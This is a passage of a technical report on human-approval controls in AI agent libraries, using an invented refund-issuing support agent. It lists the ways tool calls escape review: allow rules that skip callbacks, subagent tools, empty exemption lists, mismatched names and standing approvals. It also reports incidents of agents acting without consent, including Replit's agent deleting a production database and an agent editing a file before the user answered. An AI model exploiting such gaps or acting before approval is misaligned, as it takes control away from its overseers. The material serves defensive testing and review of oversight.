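Most of these libraries leave an unanswered call waiting. The table shows what happens when the application never supplies a decision.

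| Library | Documentation date | With no answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | April 2026 | Run stays paused | Developer builds one |
| LangChain | November 2026 | Waits indefinitely | Developer builds one |
| AI SDK | November 2026 | Tool doesn't run | Developer builds one |
| Claude Agent SDK, with a callback | November 2026 | Waits until the callback returns | Developer builds one into the callback |
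| Pydantic AI, waiting in its own process | November 2026 | Waits without limit | Optional `timeout`, then denies |
| Chat SDK, `requestApproval` | July 2026 | Waits indefinitely | Optional `timeout`, then returns "not approved" |
| Qwen Code SDK | Undated guide | Denies after 60 seconds | Built in |

Waiting for approval keeps the money safe, but the customer gets neither a refund nor an explanation. A waiting call can also be hard to notice in a headless run. With OpenAI's SDK, the run returns normally with the refund still in `interruptions`, so a nightly script that prints only the final answer would probably print nothing useful and exit without an error. The problem is easier to notice in Pydantic AI, because an unresolved call fails the run unless the developer has declared pending requests as an allowed output.

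A run that is waiting for approval can be lost if its process stops. Pydantic AI loses the run if it is waiting in an ordinary process that restarts, and the manager's answer then produces an error. Mastra's default store also loses paused runs when the process exits, but with persistent storage, `listSuspendedRuns()` can find them again. The Claude Agent SDK keeps a run paused for as long as the callback takes. For long waits, Anthropic recommends a hook that returns `defer`, which lets the process exit and the run resume later from the saved session.

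Denying the call after a deadline is usually better for a refund. When a Pydantic AI timeout expires, the library denies the pending approvals and tells the model that no decision arrived, so the agent can explain the delay to the customer. The TypeScript version of the Claude Agent SDK has a `permissionPrompts: 'none'` option for jobs that never have a reviewer. Anthropic says that with this option set, Claude Code denies calls that need approval without consulting the callback, unless a hook approves them first.

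None of the libraries in the table documents approving a call when nobody answers, but application code can do so by mistake. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to its agent library, the first example waits up to seven days for approval of an expense and then processes it without checking the result. A later example treats an empty result as a timeout. If an expired wait returns an empty result, code copied from the first example will process every expense that a manager ignores for seven days.

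Even a real approval can be out of date. If a colleague refunds order 1042 by hand while the agent's request is waiting, the manager's approval could cause a second refund. LangChain advises rereading outside data after a long pause, before making the change. The refund function is a good place for this check because it runs after the approval.

### Samples that approve without asking anyone

The order-cancellation sample from OpenAI, mentioned earlier, sets the option correctly and then answers every request itself. Shortened, it does this:

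```ts
needsApproval: true,      // on the cancel_order tool

for (const item of result.interruptions) {
  state.approve(item);    // nobody has been asked
}
```

In the sample, the agent has no more human supervision than it would with the option off. This is easy to miss, because the run does pause before the cancellation goes through, and a colleague who searches the code for `needsApproval` will find it set to `true`.

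Like OpenAI's, sample code from several other frameworks approves requests without asking a person. The first Pydantic AI example approves everything, with a note that real handlers typically decide call by call. Mastra's quickstart approves each deletion as soon as the request arrives. A Strands Agents sample has a comment saying that the developer should show the request to the user, but the code then supplies "yes". AI SDK's sample also hard-codes its approval, as described earlier.

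These samples have to finish without a person, and it is reasonable to expect developers to replace the approval line. Still, asking a person for approval would take only a few more lines. OpenAI's separate guide to the JavaScript SDK includes a short `confirm` function that asks at the terminal. A sample could also reject by default. If a developer forgot to replace `state.reject(item)`, no refunds would go out and someone would soon complain, whereas a forgotten `state.approve(item)` would cause no complaints until a refund went wrong.

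### What the reviewing system costs

Approval takes little code to add to a tool that one developer runs in a terminal. Strands Agents prompts in the terminal if the developer passes `ask: 'stdio'` in TypeScript, and the OpenAI loop above needs only a function that reads an answer.

A shop with several managers needs much more. Cloudflare's guide gives a fair idea of the parts: a list of pending requests, a page with buttons, a reminder after four hours, escalation after 24, a table recording each decision, and a way to require two approvers. Its code is only a starting point. The reminder and escalation functions only write to the log. The sample sets the amount on each request to zero, with a comment that the real value should come from elsewhere, and its Approve button records "admin" as the approver no matter who clicks it.

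The system also has to establish who is answering the approval request. Pydantic AI identifies a waiting run by a token, and anyone who can use the token can approve the refund or change its amount. Pydantic therefore tells developers to check the approver's authority in their own code.

Ready-made parts can save some of this work. Chat SDK's `requestApproval`, described in Vercel's *Approvals*, posts a card with Approve and Deny buttons in a chat, verifies who clicked, and keeps waiting through restarts. It requires Vercel's Workflow SDK, and the developer has to call `requestApproval` before the refund. By default, anyone who can see the card can approve, so a customer could approve the refund if the card were posted in their conversation. Vercel recommends naming the approvers for anything consequential.

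For most products with more than one user, turning approval on means building and maintaining a small internal application and paying someone to answer approval requests. That is a lot of work and expense for an agent that only looks up orders, but it is easier to justify for one that issues refunds. A shop that issues refunds only through Stripe may be able to avoid most of it by using Stripe's own confirmation.

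## Checking that the approval step covers every tool call

A shop that has built a review system still has to make sure that every refund goes through it. With most of the mistakes below, the run finishes without an error and the refund is paid, but the manager never receives an approval request. A developer therefore has to look for these gaps, first in the settings and then with a test.

### Callbacks that Claude Code never calls

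Suppose the shop's developer uses the TypeScript version of the Claude Agent SDK and writes an approval callback that rejects refunds above $50. The developer also lists the refund tool in `allowedTools`, thinking that this only makes the tool available:

```ts
const options = {
  allowedTools: ['mcp__shop__issue_refund'],
  canUseTool: rejectOver50,
};
```

The developer expects the callback to check every refund. But the allow rule approves the call before Claude Code gets to the callback, so an $800 refund goes out and the callback's log stays empty.

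The SDK now warns about this when the program creates the query. It emits a Node.js process warning that has the code `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED` and lists the tools for which the callback won't run. According to Anthropic, the two triggers are an `allowedTools` entry that is only a tool name and `bypassPermissions` mode. The warning doesn't stop anything from running, and on a server it may end up in a log that nobody reads. An application can listen for it with `process.on('warning', ...)`, so developers could write an automated test that fails whenever the code appears.

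The approval callback may not cover every tool call even if the SDK gives no warning. The SDK doesn't warn about entries with a condition, such as `Bash(ls *)`, or about `acceptEdits` mode, and its check can't detect allow rules in settings files. If a colleague's settings file allows `issue_refund`, Claude Code skips the callback without warning. Anthropic describes the warning only for TypeScript, so Python developers may not get it.

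Removing the tool from `allowedTools` fixes the example. Anthropic recommends a `PreToolUse` hook for checks that must run regardless of other settings. The hook runs even for calls that a rule or mode would approve, and its denials hold even in `bypassPermissions` mode. In TypeScript, the developer can also give a custom tool the `always_ask` policy, which stops allow rules from approving calls to it. The `auto`, `plan` and `bypassPermissions` modes can still approve those calls before the callback runs.

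In `plan` mode, when `auto` mode is available, Claude Code sends some calls to the classifier instead of the callback, including calls to MCP tools that their server marks as read-only. A call to a refund tool falsely marked as read-only could therefore go to the classifier when the developer expected a manager to see it. Setting `useAutoModeDuringPlan` to `false` turns this routing off.

In Python, the callback also needs streaming mode and a `PreToolUse` hook that only keeps the connection open, according to the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's guide. Without the hook, the stream closes before Claude Code can call the callback.

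An allow list doesn't restrict `bypassPermissions` mode. A developer who lists only `find_order` and assumes the agent can't issue refunds would find refund calls in the run's history, with no denials. In TypeScript, the warning would help only if the developer has also supplied a callback. Adding `issue_refund` to `disallowed_tools` blocks refund calls even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### An empty list that may switch approval off

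The forum report mentioned earlier concerns the Responses API's list of tools that may skip approval:

```
"require_approval": {"never": {"tool_names": ["find_order"]}}
```

According to OpenAI's description, an empty list should exempt no tools from approval. *Response API* reports that no approval requests arrived, although the developer expected every tool on the server to wait for approval.

This is one undated user report, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it or announced a fix. A March 2026 copy of the thread has no reply. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby library, describes the field as a list of tools that never require approval and doesn't mention the empty case.

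If the report is right, exemption lists that a program builds are the most dangerous. Suppose the shop exempts only `find_order` from approval, then removes it so that lookups will wait too. The list would then be empty, so lookups still wouldn't wait and refunds would stop waiting as well.

The API's output would show the problem, because the refund would appear as an `mcp_call` item with a null `approval_request_id` and no `mcp_approval_request` before it. If the application uses `store=true` and the organization doesn't have Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps this data for 30 days, so a team can check past refunds.

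The forum poster's workaround is to send `"always"` whenever the list is empty:

```python
exempt = [name for name in tool_names if skips_approval(name)]
require_approval = (
    {"never": {"tool_names": exempt}} if exempt else "always"
)
```

This is worth doing even if OpenAI has since fixed the problem, because both forms should mean the same thing. The poster also saw odd results from combining a `never` list with an `always` list but didn't investigate, so the combination is worth testing for anyone who needs both.

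### Tools outside the approval system

Some tools run where the library's approval rules don't apply. In AI SDK, the main agent calls a subagent through a tool, and the rules don't cover the subagent's own tools. If the shop moves refunds from its main agent to a billing subagent, the developer can't keep the approval rule, because AI SDK's *Subagents* states that all of a subagent's tools must execute automatically. As of November 2026, `toolApproval` still excludes subagent tools, according to AI SDK's approval guide.

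An auditor who searches the main agent's history for refunds may also miss this one. In the simplest version of this pattern, the subagent returns only its final text, so the main agent's history would contain a call to the billing tool and a sentence such as "The customer has been refunded", but no `issueRefund` call.

Keeping the refund tool on the main agent is better than requiring approval for the call that starts the subagent. If the developer required approval for that call, the manager would see the task, perhaps "Resolve the complaint about order 1042", before anyone knew whether it would lead to a refund or how large the refund would be.

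OpenAI's Agents SDK handles this case well. A refund might need approval after a handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, or inside an agent wrapped with `as_tool`. In both cases, the SDK returns the request in the outer run's `interruptions`. The application approves it there and resumes the original top-level agent.

But the SDK's OpenAI tools guide also shows a function tool that starts a separate run by calling `Runner.run` and returns the second agent's final output. If that agent tried to issue a refund that needs approval, the request would probably stay in the inner result's `interruptions`, which the sample doesn't check. The refund wouldn't be issued, and the manager wouldn't see the request.

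In the Claude Agent SDK, a subagent can have a looser permission mode than the main session. If the main session is in `default` or `dontAsk` mode, the subagent runs in the mode set in its own definition. If that mode is `acceptEdits`, the subagent could delete `old_export.csv` even when the main agent couldn't. Claude Code v2.1.267 and later ignore `bypassPermissions` in a subagent's definition, but earlier versions don't.

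In AI SDK, a `toolApproval` entry for a provider-executed tool has no effect, even though it looks like an approval step in the code. You can tell because the tool's result arrives without an approval request.

OpenAI's Python SDK has no approval option for shells that OpenAI hosts, and OpenAI's JavaScript guide lists approval options only for local shells. In the Python SDK, the developer can still disable the hosted shell's network access or list the domains it may reach. If that list includes the payments company's domain and the developer has supplied a secret for it, a shell command could request a refund directly without calling `issue_refund`, and a rule on that tool would not apply.

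A tool can also contain an agent. OpenAI's experimental `codex_tool` lets an agent hand work to Codex, which can run shell commands, edit files and use MCP tools within a single call. OpenAI's example sets Codex's own approval policy to `"never"`. An approval rule on the outer agent's refund tool doesn't cover a refund tool that Codex can reach through MCP.

One approval can cover more actions than the reviewer realizes. When an agent operates a computer through OpenAI's JavaScript SDK, a single request can contain a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. OpenAI tells developers who build their own approval screen to read both the newer list of actions and the older single-action field. If the screen reads only the older field, the reviewer could approve a click that it doesn't show.

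### Names that don't match

Many approval settings identify tools by name, and Agno's are case-sensitive. With `requires_confirmation_tools=["Issue_Refund"]`, a call to `issue_refund` would run without the approval prompt the developer expects.

A server can cause the same mismatch by renaming a tool, as Agno's documentation server did. Agno points out that the server's old address doesn't prove which version is running. The developer has to list the server's tools and compare the names with the approval settings.

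Name patterns can cover tools added later, but only if those tools follow the naming convention. One Mastra example requires approval for any tool whose name starts with `delete_`. Under that rule, tools named `remove_customer` or `bulk_delete` would run without approval.

Two tools can also have the same name. Solanky (2026) reports in *Catch duplicate tool names before they cause silent conflicts* that Agno used to replace one definition with the other without warning. If one version of `issue_refund` required confirmation and the other didn't, the agent's behavior could depend on which one Agno kept. Since May 2026, Agno has warned developers when they register a duplicate.

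Rules can also disappear when code replaces them. AI SDK lets a developer set approval rules for each request, and the sample in its guide returns a new `toolApproval` object containing only a rule for `runCommand`. If the agent already had a rule for `issueRefund`, the new object would replace the old one and leave refunds without a rule, unless the library merges the two. The guide doesn't mention merging.

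All these mistakes do the most harm in libraries such as LangChain, which run unlisted tools. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating AI models, instead rejects any call that no approver handles once a developer turns approval on, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*. But the guide's example ends with a rule that automatically approves everything not already listed. If a developer misspelled `bash` in an earlier rule, that final rule would automatically approve shell commands that Inspect would otherwise reject.

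Tools that a server adds later need a separate check. OpenAI's API normally fetches a server's tool list once and doesn't fetch it again while the list remains in the conversation. A new tool might therefore be missing from a long conversation but available in the next one, with no change to the shop's code. The `mcp_list_tools` item in the API's output shows what the model received:

```python
reviewed = {"find_order", "issue_refund"}

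for item in response.output:
    if item.type == "mcp_list_tools":
        added = {tool.name for tool in item.tools} - reviewed
        if added:
            alert_team(added)
```

This check can come too late, because the API may list the tools and call one of them within the same request. Setting `allowed_tools` to the reviewed names keeps new tools from the model, so it can't call them before the check. Neither measure detects a change in what a tool does if its name stays the same, so refunds should wait for approval even when the names match.

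### Approvals that last beyond one decision

Suppose a manager approves an $80 refund in OpenAI's SDK and the application passes `always_approve=True`. Later that day, the run pauses again for approval to cancel an order, and the application stores the paused run. On a later day, a colleague approves the cancellation, the run resumes, and the agent issues an $800 refund without pausing for approval. The colleague may not know about the manager's decision.

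Supplying new context when the run resumes may not clear that decision. The JavaScript SDK's `fromStringWithContext` defaults to `'merge'`, which copies stored approvals into the context the developer provides. The alternative, `'replace'`, uses the new context as it is. A developer who wants refunds to wait for approval again can test `'replace'` or, more simply, avoid standing approvals for refunds.

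The Claude Agent SDK can keep an approval after the run ends. If a reviewer chooses "always", the callback can return a suggested rule that Claude Code writes to `.claude/settings.local.json`. Future sessions that load this file skip the prompt for matching calls. The shadowed-callback warning doesn't cover rules in settings files. On a server that several managers use, one person's "always" could remove the prompt for everyone, so the team should review this file along with the code.

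Approval records held by the client need verification on the server, which AI SDK offers as an option.

### A test for every path

A test can catch many of these mistakes without anyone having to predict them. In a copy of the product, the developer replaces the refund function with one that only records that it ran. The replacement must keep the tool's real name and approval settings. A tool called `test_refund` wouldn't match a rule written for `issue_refund`, so testing it wouldn't show whether real refunds require approval.

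This version for OpenAI's Python SDK tests direct calls, handoffs and subagents, and saves and reloads the paused run each time:

```python
import asyncio, json
from importlib.metadata import version
from agents import Agent, Runner, RunState, function_tool

ran = []

@function_tool(needs_approval=True)
async def issue_refund(order: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund an order."""
    ran.append((order, amount))
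    return "Refund issued"

billing = Agent(name="Billing", tools=[issue_refund],
    instructions="Issue the refund the user asks for.")

paths = {
    "direct": billing,
    "handoff": Agent(name="Desk", handoffs=[billing],
        instructions="Hand every refund to Billing."),
    "subagent": Agent(name="Lead",
        instructions="Use billing_helper for refunds.",
        tools=[billing.as_tool(
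            tool_name="billing_helper",
            tool_description="Issues refunds.")]),
}

async def main():
    print(version("openai-agents"))
    for path, agent in paths.items():
        ran.clear()
        result = await Runner.run(agent, "Refund $80 on order 1042.")
        assert not ran, f"{path}: ran before a decision"
        assert result.interruptions, f"{path}: no request, try again"

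        saved = result.to_state().to_string()
        state = await RunState.from_json(agent, json.loads(saved))
        assert not ran, f"{path}: ran while reloading"
        for item in result.interruptions:
            state.approve(item)
        await Runner.run(agent, state)
        assert len(ran) == 1, f"{path}: ran {len(ran)} times"

asyncio.run(main())
```

The test tool must record nothing before the approval decision. OpenAI documents that the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, even after a handoff or inside a nested agent. The script can approve its own requests because the tool moves no money. It checks that the refund runs once after approval, since an empty record could also mean that the test tool is broken. Approval itself can also fail. Before v2.1.207, Claude Code denied a call if the approving callback didn't return the tool's input.

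The remaining paths depend more on how the team deploys the product.

| Path | How to test it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Ask the main agent for a refund | A skipped callback or a misspelled name |
| Handoff | Have one agent pass the request to another | A rule that exists only on the first agent |
| Subagent | Have the main agent delegate the refund | Tools that can't wait for approval |
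| Remote server | Put the recording tool on a test MCP server | An empty-list problem or an SDK default of `"never"` |
| After a resume | Approve one refund, then request another in the same run | A standing approval |
| Headless run | Start the nightly job with nobody available to answer | A mode or settings file that approves calls |

The remote server has to keep the record itself, because the client's history may be incomplete. The developer should then add a second recording tool that no approval setting mentions and request it too. If it runs, the product will also run tools that the server's operator adds later.

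The headless test should use the deployed job's settings files, environment variables and model provider, because running it on a laptop may give a different result. This could have happened during the weeks when a telemetry setting changed the Claude Agent SDK's starting mode. The tool should record nothing, and the job should report that the refund is pending or denied.

The agent's messages can't replace the record. *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a user's report on Google's AI developer forum, describes a coding agent that asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn, before the user could answer. The report is unconfirmed, but the basic loop allows this because one model reply can contain both a question and a tool call.

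Provider-executed tools need a manual check because the developer can't replace their code with a recorder. The team can list these tools and note whether the provider offers an approval option for each. If an approval rule depends on the refund amount, the test should include refunds just below and just above the limit, and one with no amount if the tool allows it.

The team should repeat the test at every library upgrade and keep the printed version with the result. Scheduled runs are also useful for products that connect to remote servers, since the tools on those servers can change even if the team hasn't upgraded anything.

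## Working out how much supervision a finished product has

An auditor, a customer's security team or the product's own developers can work out which tool calls wait for a person's approval by starting with the library's default and then checking each tool in turn.

### The review, tool by tool

1. List every tool the model can call, including tools from remote servers and those that belong to subagents. If the agent can issue a refund through `issue_refund` and also through a shell command, list both.
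2. For each tool, find out what executes it: the developer's program, the model provider's systems, or another agent that the tool starts. This determines which approval settings can hold the call.
3. Read the approval setting that applies there. If the team has set nothing, look up the default for the installed version, and test it if the documentation is unclear.
4. Look for anything that overrides the setting, such as a settings file, an environment variable, a callback that approves everything or a standing approval. Check the tool's server too, because it may ask for confirmation itself.
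5. Take the logs from a typical week and count, for each tool, the calls that ran at once, the calls that waited for a person and the calls that the software refused. A call that waited for a rule or a classifier doesn't count as waiting for a person.

The first step matters because most agents can do the same thing in several ways. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents with at least 100 GitHub stars each. In 152 of them, they found overlapping routes to similar capabilities, so a control on one route might not cover another. In 123, an action that the software checks in interactive use might be reachable in another mode, such as a headless run. Dai and colleagues present these findings as places to check, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

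Overrides are common as well. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines vendors' documentation for coding agents and the services around them, and identifies 15 mechanisms that compel a person to act. For 13 of these, the vendor's documentation describes the mechanism as something a reader can turn on, turn off or may get permission to bypass. GitHub's branch protection, for example, does not by default apply all its restrictions to administrators. If a rule on who may commit code blocks GitHub's cloud agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the rule's bypass list, so a reviewer has to read that list as well as the rule.

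A permissive setting can also have no effect. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file sets `bypassPermissions`, a terminal session still starts in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from that setting that Claude Code was running without approval.

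The logs should cover whole sessions, because supervision can fall as a session goes on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the defaults of several agent products and argues that even strict defaults become more permissive as users grant approvals. For example, a test of one refund would not show whether a standing approval allows the next nineteen refunds without review.

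### An invented support agent under six setups

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop's support agent handles 100 tickets and makes 260 tool calls.

| Tool | Calls | Changes something |
|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | 100 | No |
| `email_customer` | 100 | Yes |
| `issue_refund` | 20 | Yes |
| `cancel_order` | 10 | Yes |
| Write tools on a remote MCP server | 30 | Yes |

Of the 260 calls, 160 change something. The first four tools are functions in the shop's own program. The remote server sends no confirmation requests of its own. The agent attempts the same calls in every setup, and each review takes a manager 30 seconds.

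| Setup | Run at once | Wait for a person | Refused | Changes that run without review | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, remote approval option omitted | 230 | 30 | 0 | 130 | 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's JavaScript SDK, nothing set | 260 | 0 | 0 | 160 | None |
| LangChain, no middleware | 260 | 0 | 0 | 160 | None |
| LangChain, middleware lists refunds only | 240 | 20 | 0 | 140 | 10 minutes |
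| Strands handler, no allowed list | 0 | 260 | 0 | 0 | 130 minutes |
| Claude Agent SDK, no callback | 0 | 0 | 260 | 0 | None |

With the Responses API, OpenAI requests approval for the 30 remote writes, and the shop's own loop runs the other 230 calls immediately. A manager sees all 30 requests only if the application shows each one instead of answering it in code.

The JavaScript row assumes that the developer connects the remote server with `hostedMcpTool` and that the April 2026 default of `'never'` still applies. Function tools also run without approval, so no tool call in this row waits for a person to approve it.

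With LangChain, the shop's program connects to the remote server and loads its tools as ordinary LangChain tools. Without the middleware, all 260 calls run. In the next row, the mapping lists only `issue_refund`, so LangChain runs the other 240 calls immediately.

The Strands Agents handler holds every call for review, including order look-ups, if the developer leaves its risk classifier and trust option off. Reviewing the look-ups takes 50 of the 130 minutes. Adding `find_order` to the allowed list would leave 160 reviews, which take 80 minutes. Reviewing every change would also take 80 minutes with any of the other libraries.

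The last row assumes Claude Code v2.1.302 or later in `default` mode, with no hooks or rules, including in the settings files. All the tools are custom functions or come from an MCP server, so Claude Code should deny even the look-ups. A real agent would probably give up on each ticket after the first denial, so it wouldn't attempt all 260 calls.

The reviewer needs to count refusals separately. In the table, the Claude setup and the LangChain setup without middleware both have zero calls waiting for a person, but the Claude setup issues no refunds, while the LangChain setup issues 20 without review.

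The total can also mislead because it doesn't show which calls are held. The Responses API setup holds 30 calls, but none of them is a refund made with `issue_refund`. The refunds-only LangChain setup holds only 20 calls, but these include all of those refunds. Whether the shop should care more about refunds or remote writes depends on what the remote server does, so the reviewer should report the count for each tool.

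Eighty minutes per 100 tickets is 48 seconds per ticket, which may be more time than the shop saves by using an agent for simple requests. The estimate depends on each review taking 30 seconds, and a manager who opens the order to check it will need longer. At five seconds each, the 160 reviews would take about 13 minutes, but the manager could hardly read the emails in that time.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents about seven types of agent action. Of 203 respondents, 130 (64%) often approved at least one type without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often.

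These percentages come from developers' own reports about coding, so they don't carry over to a manager approving refunds. But they are a good reason to treat the number of calls that wait for approval as an upper limit on the number that somebody examines. A reviewer with access to the logs could also check how quickly approvals arrive.

### Do products keep the library's default?

If most developers leave the approval option unset, library authors in effect set the supervision level of many products they never see. To test this, researchers would need to know how many products leave the option unset and how many of those have an approval step elsewhere. As of November 2026, no published study seems to have measured this directly, though several come close.

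*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant sample, 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that use one of five agent frameworks. LangChain and its companion LangGraph account for 3,823 of them, and OpenAI's Agents SDK for 442. The paper's program reads each project's source code and draws a graph of its agents, tools and "control policies", which include approval settings, guardrails and permission checks.

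Wang and colleagues don't report how often developers set an approval option, but they give totals for a smaller sample of 60 projects, 59 of which the program could analyze. It found 314 tools and other capabilities and 60 control policies. Even if every policy were an approval setting, there would be only about one for every five capabilities. This fits the claim that developers mostly leave the approval default unchanged, but it isn't the rate at which they change it, because one LangChain mapping can cover many tools and a few projects may contain most of the policies. The program is also less effective on structures that developers write without the framework's own functions, so it could miss an approval prompt inside the refund function.

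The same study found 238 projects in which text from a prompt could influence what a sensitive tool does, such as sending data out or running a command. The study's definition also covers paths with an approval step between the agent and the tool, so the figure doesn't measure how many projects lack one.

Other evidence comes from repositories whose developers use a finished coding agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analyzed 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 configuration files for coding agents, of which only 31 (0.5%) declared explicit permissions. By comparison, 33% of workflow files for GitHub Actions, which run automated jobs, did so. The paper calls the 0.5% figure indicative, because its parser was fragile and a few errors would change the result. The comparison may also exaggerate developers' carelessness, because many of the files counted,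 such as `CLAUDE.md`, hold written instructions for the model, and developers would not normally put permission settings there.

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 2,853 projects that use coding agents among 32,564 established software projects, and counted their settings files separately. No more than 20% of the 1,297 repositories with Claude Code contained a project settings file, compared with 62% of the 175 with Gemini. The study didn't check whether the files changed any approval setting, and developers can also keep personal settings outside the repository. Still, a repository without a settings file can't pass on a stricter approval rule to anyone who clones it.

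Both studies are about people who use a coding agent, so they only suggest what a team building its own product on a library would do. *AgentWorm* (2026) bears more directly on whether products inherit defaults, because it finds that configuration templates for the agent framework OpenClaw pass on insecure ones.

Surveys of finished products can show how products differ in the control they give users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), for example, documents 30 widely used agents in six categories, including autonomy and control. Tracing a product's approval step back to a library also requires knowing which library and version the vendor used and which options its developers set. Vendors may not publish any of this.

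### Incidents are weak evidence so far

If products often lacked supervision because developers left library defaults unchanged, some accidents should trace back to those defaults. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes permissive defaults as "the source of every public incident in our corpus". Its example is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database.

The comparison covers only what finished products allow before the user configures anything. It does not show that Replit or any other vendor took its default from a library. The permissive group also includes Cursor's Auto-Run and the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI, although users might have to switch these modes on. Nobody can calculate whether permissive products have more accidents per user than strict ones without knowing how many people use each kind.

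Vulnerability reports are linked more closely to libraries. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a security scanner for agent applications, cites two LangChain vulnerabilities from 2023, CVE-2023-29374 and CVE-2023-36258. In each case, an attacker could get a LangChain component to run arbitrary code through Python's `exec` function. A product that used the component could inherit the flaw even if its own developers wrote no unsafe code. However, the flaw was in how the component executed code, and the citations don't connect it to an approval option that developers had left unset.

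### The case that product teams decide for themselves

The opposing claim is that the library's default matters little, because product teams think about approval and add their own prompts where they need them. Popular open-source agents provide decent evidence for this. Of the 148 projects in Dai and colleagues' sample that can run commands, 137 (93%) have approval or authorization controls.

That figure probably overestimates how many projects ask a person for approval. Dai and colleagues' category also covers authentication, such as an application that requires a token for access to its local API. They recorded whether a control exists in the repository, not whether it is on by default or works. Their sample leans toward coding agents and includes only repositories with at least 100 stars, whereas Wang and colleagues collected projects by the frameworks they import. A large project with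 many users has more reason to build an approval screen than a small company's internal tool does.

Vendors of similar products also choose different defaults. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode allows most actions inside the project by default, the opposite of Codex's default. OpenCode asks only in a few cases, such as when the agent tries to read a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. Its code also contains a table of about 130 commands that controls how far an "always allow" answer extends. If a user answers "always allow" to a `git commit`, for example, the approval covers other commits but not every `git` command.

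OpenCode is permissive even though its developers clearly thought carefully about approvals. So a reviewer can't infer from a permissive product that its developers forgot about approval. Nor can a reviewer infer this from an option that a team didn't set, since the developers may have read the documentation and decided that the default suited them.

But coding agents are a favorable case for this side of the argument. Their main job is to run commands and change files on a user's machine, so their makers can hardly avoid the question of approval. A team building a support agent may think of it as a chatbot with a few functions attached, and so may not consider the question.

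### Evidence that would separate the two claims

If teams choose their approval settings deliberately, approval should depend on the tool. In most products, refunds would wait for approval and look-ups would run without it, whichever library the team used. If teams inherit the default, approval should depend on the library, as it does in the invented example.

OpenAI's Python and JavaScript SDKs appear to have opposite approval defaults for remote MCP servers, so comparing projects that use them would be a good test of whether defaults affect finished products. Researchers could collect projects in both languages that connect to servers with write tools, then work out which calls wait for approval. A large difference between the languages would suggest that the default matters, while similar results would suggest that developers set the option themselves. The researchers would need to separate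 projects that copied `"never"` from a quickstart, because the explicit setting may not reflect a decision. They would also need to match projects by purpose, since Python and JavaScript developers may build different kinds of products.

A change in a library's default would provide another test, because each product could be compared with itself before and after the change. This happened in 2026, when some Claude Agent SDK runs started in `auto` mode for a few weeks. The change affected only teams that had not set a mode themselves, and logs from that period would show how many such teams there were.

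Some of this work could begin with existing data. Wang and colleagues' graphs show whether an agent can call a tool directly or whether the tool is behind a control policy, so researchers could search the 5,399 projects again and count the sensitive tools with no policy in front of them. For coding agents, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using the settings in repositories to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with those that supervise them more closely.

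Code can show that a developer left an option unset, but not why. To find out why, researchers would have to ask developers what their library does when the option is unset, before the developers can look it up. A developer who answers correctly may have chosen the default, but one who believes that refunds wait for approval, when the library runs them immediately, did not choose that behavior.

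## Choosing the default for a library

The maintainers of an agent library decide whether a tool call, such as a refund, needs approval by default, and they decide this before anyone has written the tool. Leaving out an approval option is also a decision, because the library then runs the call without approval. Maintainers can choose from five designs, each of which burdens different people.

| Design | Who bears the cost | What a careless developer ends up with | Headless run |
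|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | The shop and its customers, when a call is wrong | An agent that issues refunds unseen | Finishes, with no review |
| Ask about everything | Developers and reviewers | A program that stops before its first answer | Stops at the first tool call |
| Ask according to declared risk | Whoever labels the tools | Review of the tools with the right labels | Stops at the first risky call |
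| Deny unless approved | Developers, who have to write rules | An agent that can do little except read | Finishes, with work missing |
| Refuse to start until the developer chooses | Every developer, once | A setting pasted from the error message | Fails at startup if nobody has chosen |

### Running everything

Like LangChain and AI SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework runs tools automatically by default. A tool's `approval_mode` defaults to `never_require`, according to Chaganti's *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*.

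The best argument for this design is that maintainers can't know what a developer's function does or who will use it. `issue_refund` might pay out real money or add a line to a test ledger. AI SDK suggests approval for tools that can modify data, spend money, execute code, send messages or access private data, but leaves developers to decide which of their tools fit that description. The argument is much weaker for tools that the maintainers wrote themselves.

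The share of calls that are harmless depends on the product, and most of the invented support agent's calls changed something. Where most calls are harmless, supporters of running calls without approval by default can also point to that, but it is a better reason to ask about only some calls than to ask about none.

Maintainers who judge a default by the complaints they receive will also tend to prefer running everything without approval. If an agent pays a wrong refund, the shop has little reason to file a bug report, because the library worked as documented. A stricter default brings complaints from developers on the first day.

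### Asking about everything

By default, OpenAI's Responses API asks for approval before every call to a remote MCP server, mainly to protect the developer's data. OpenAI also doesn't know what a tool does, but it chose the opposite default. The difference is that developers usually write their own functions, while a remote server may belong to a stranger.

OpenAI treats the strict setting as a starting point. It suggests skipping approvals once the developer trusts the server, because this reduces latency.

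The main objection is that people approve frequent prompts without reading them, and the survey of coding-agent users described earlier supports this. The survey didn't test whether fewer prompts would get more attention, but a manager who approves only refunds has more time for each one than a manager who also approves every order look-up. That favors asking only about consequential calls, which a library can do only if it can distinguish them from other calls.

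### Asking according to declared risk

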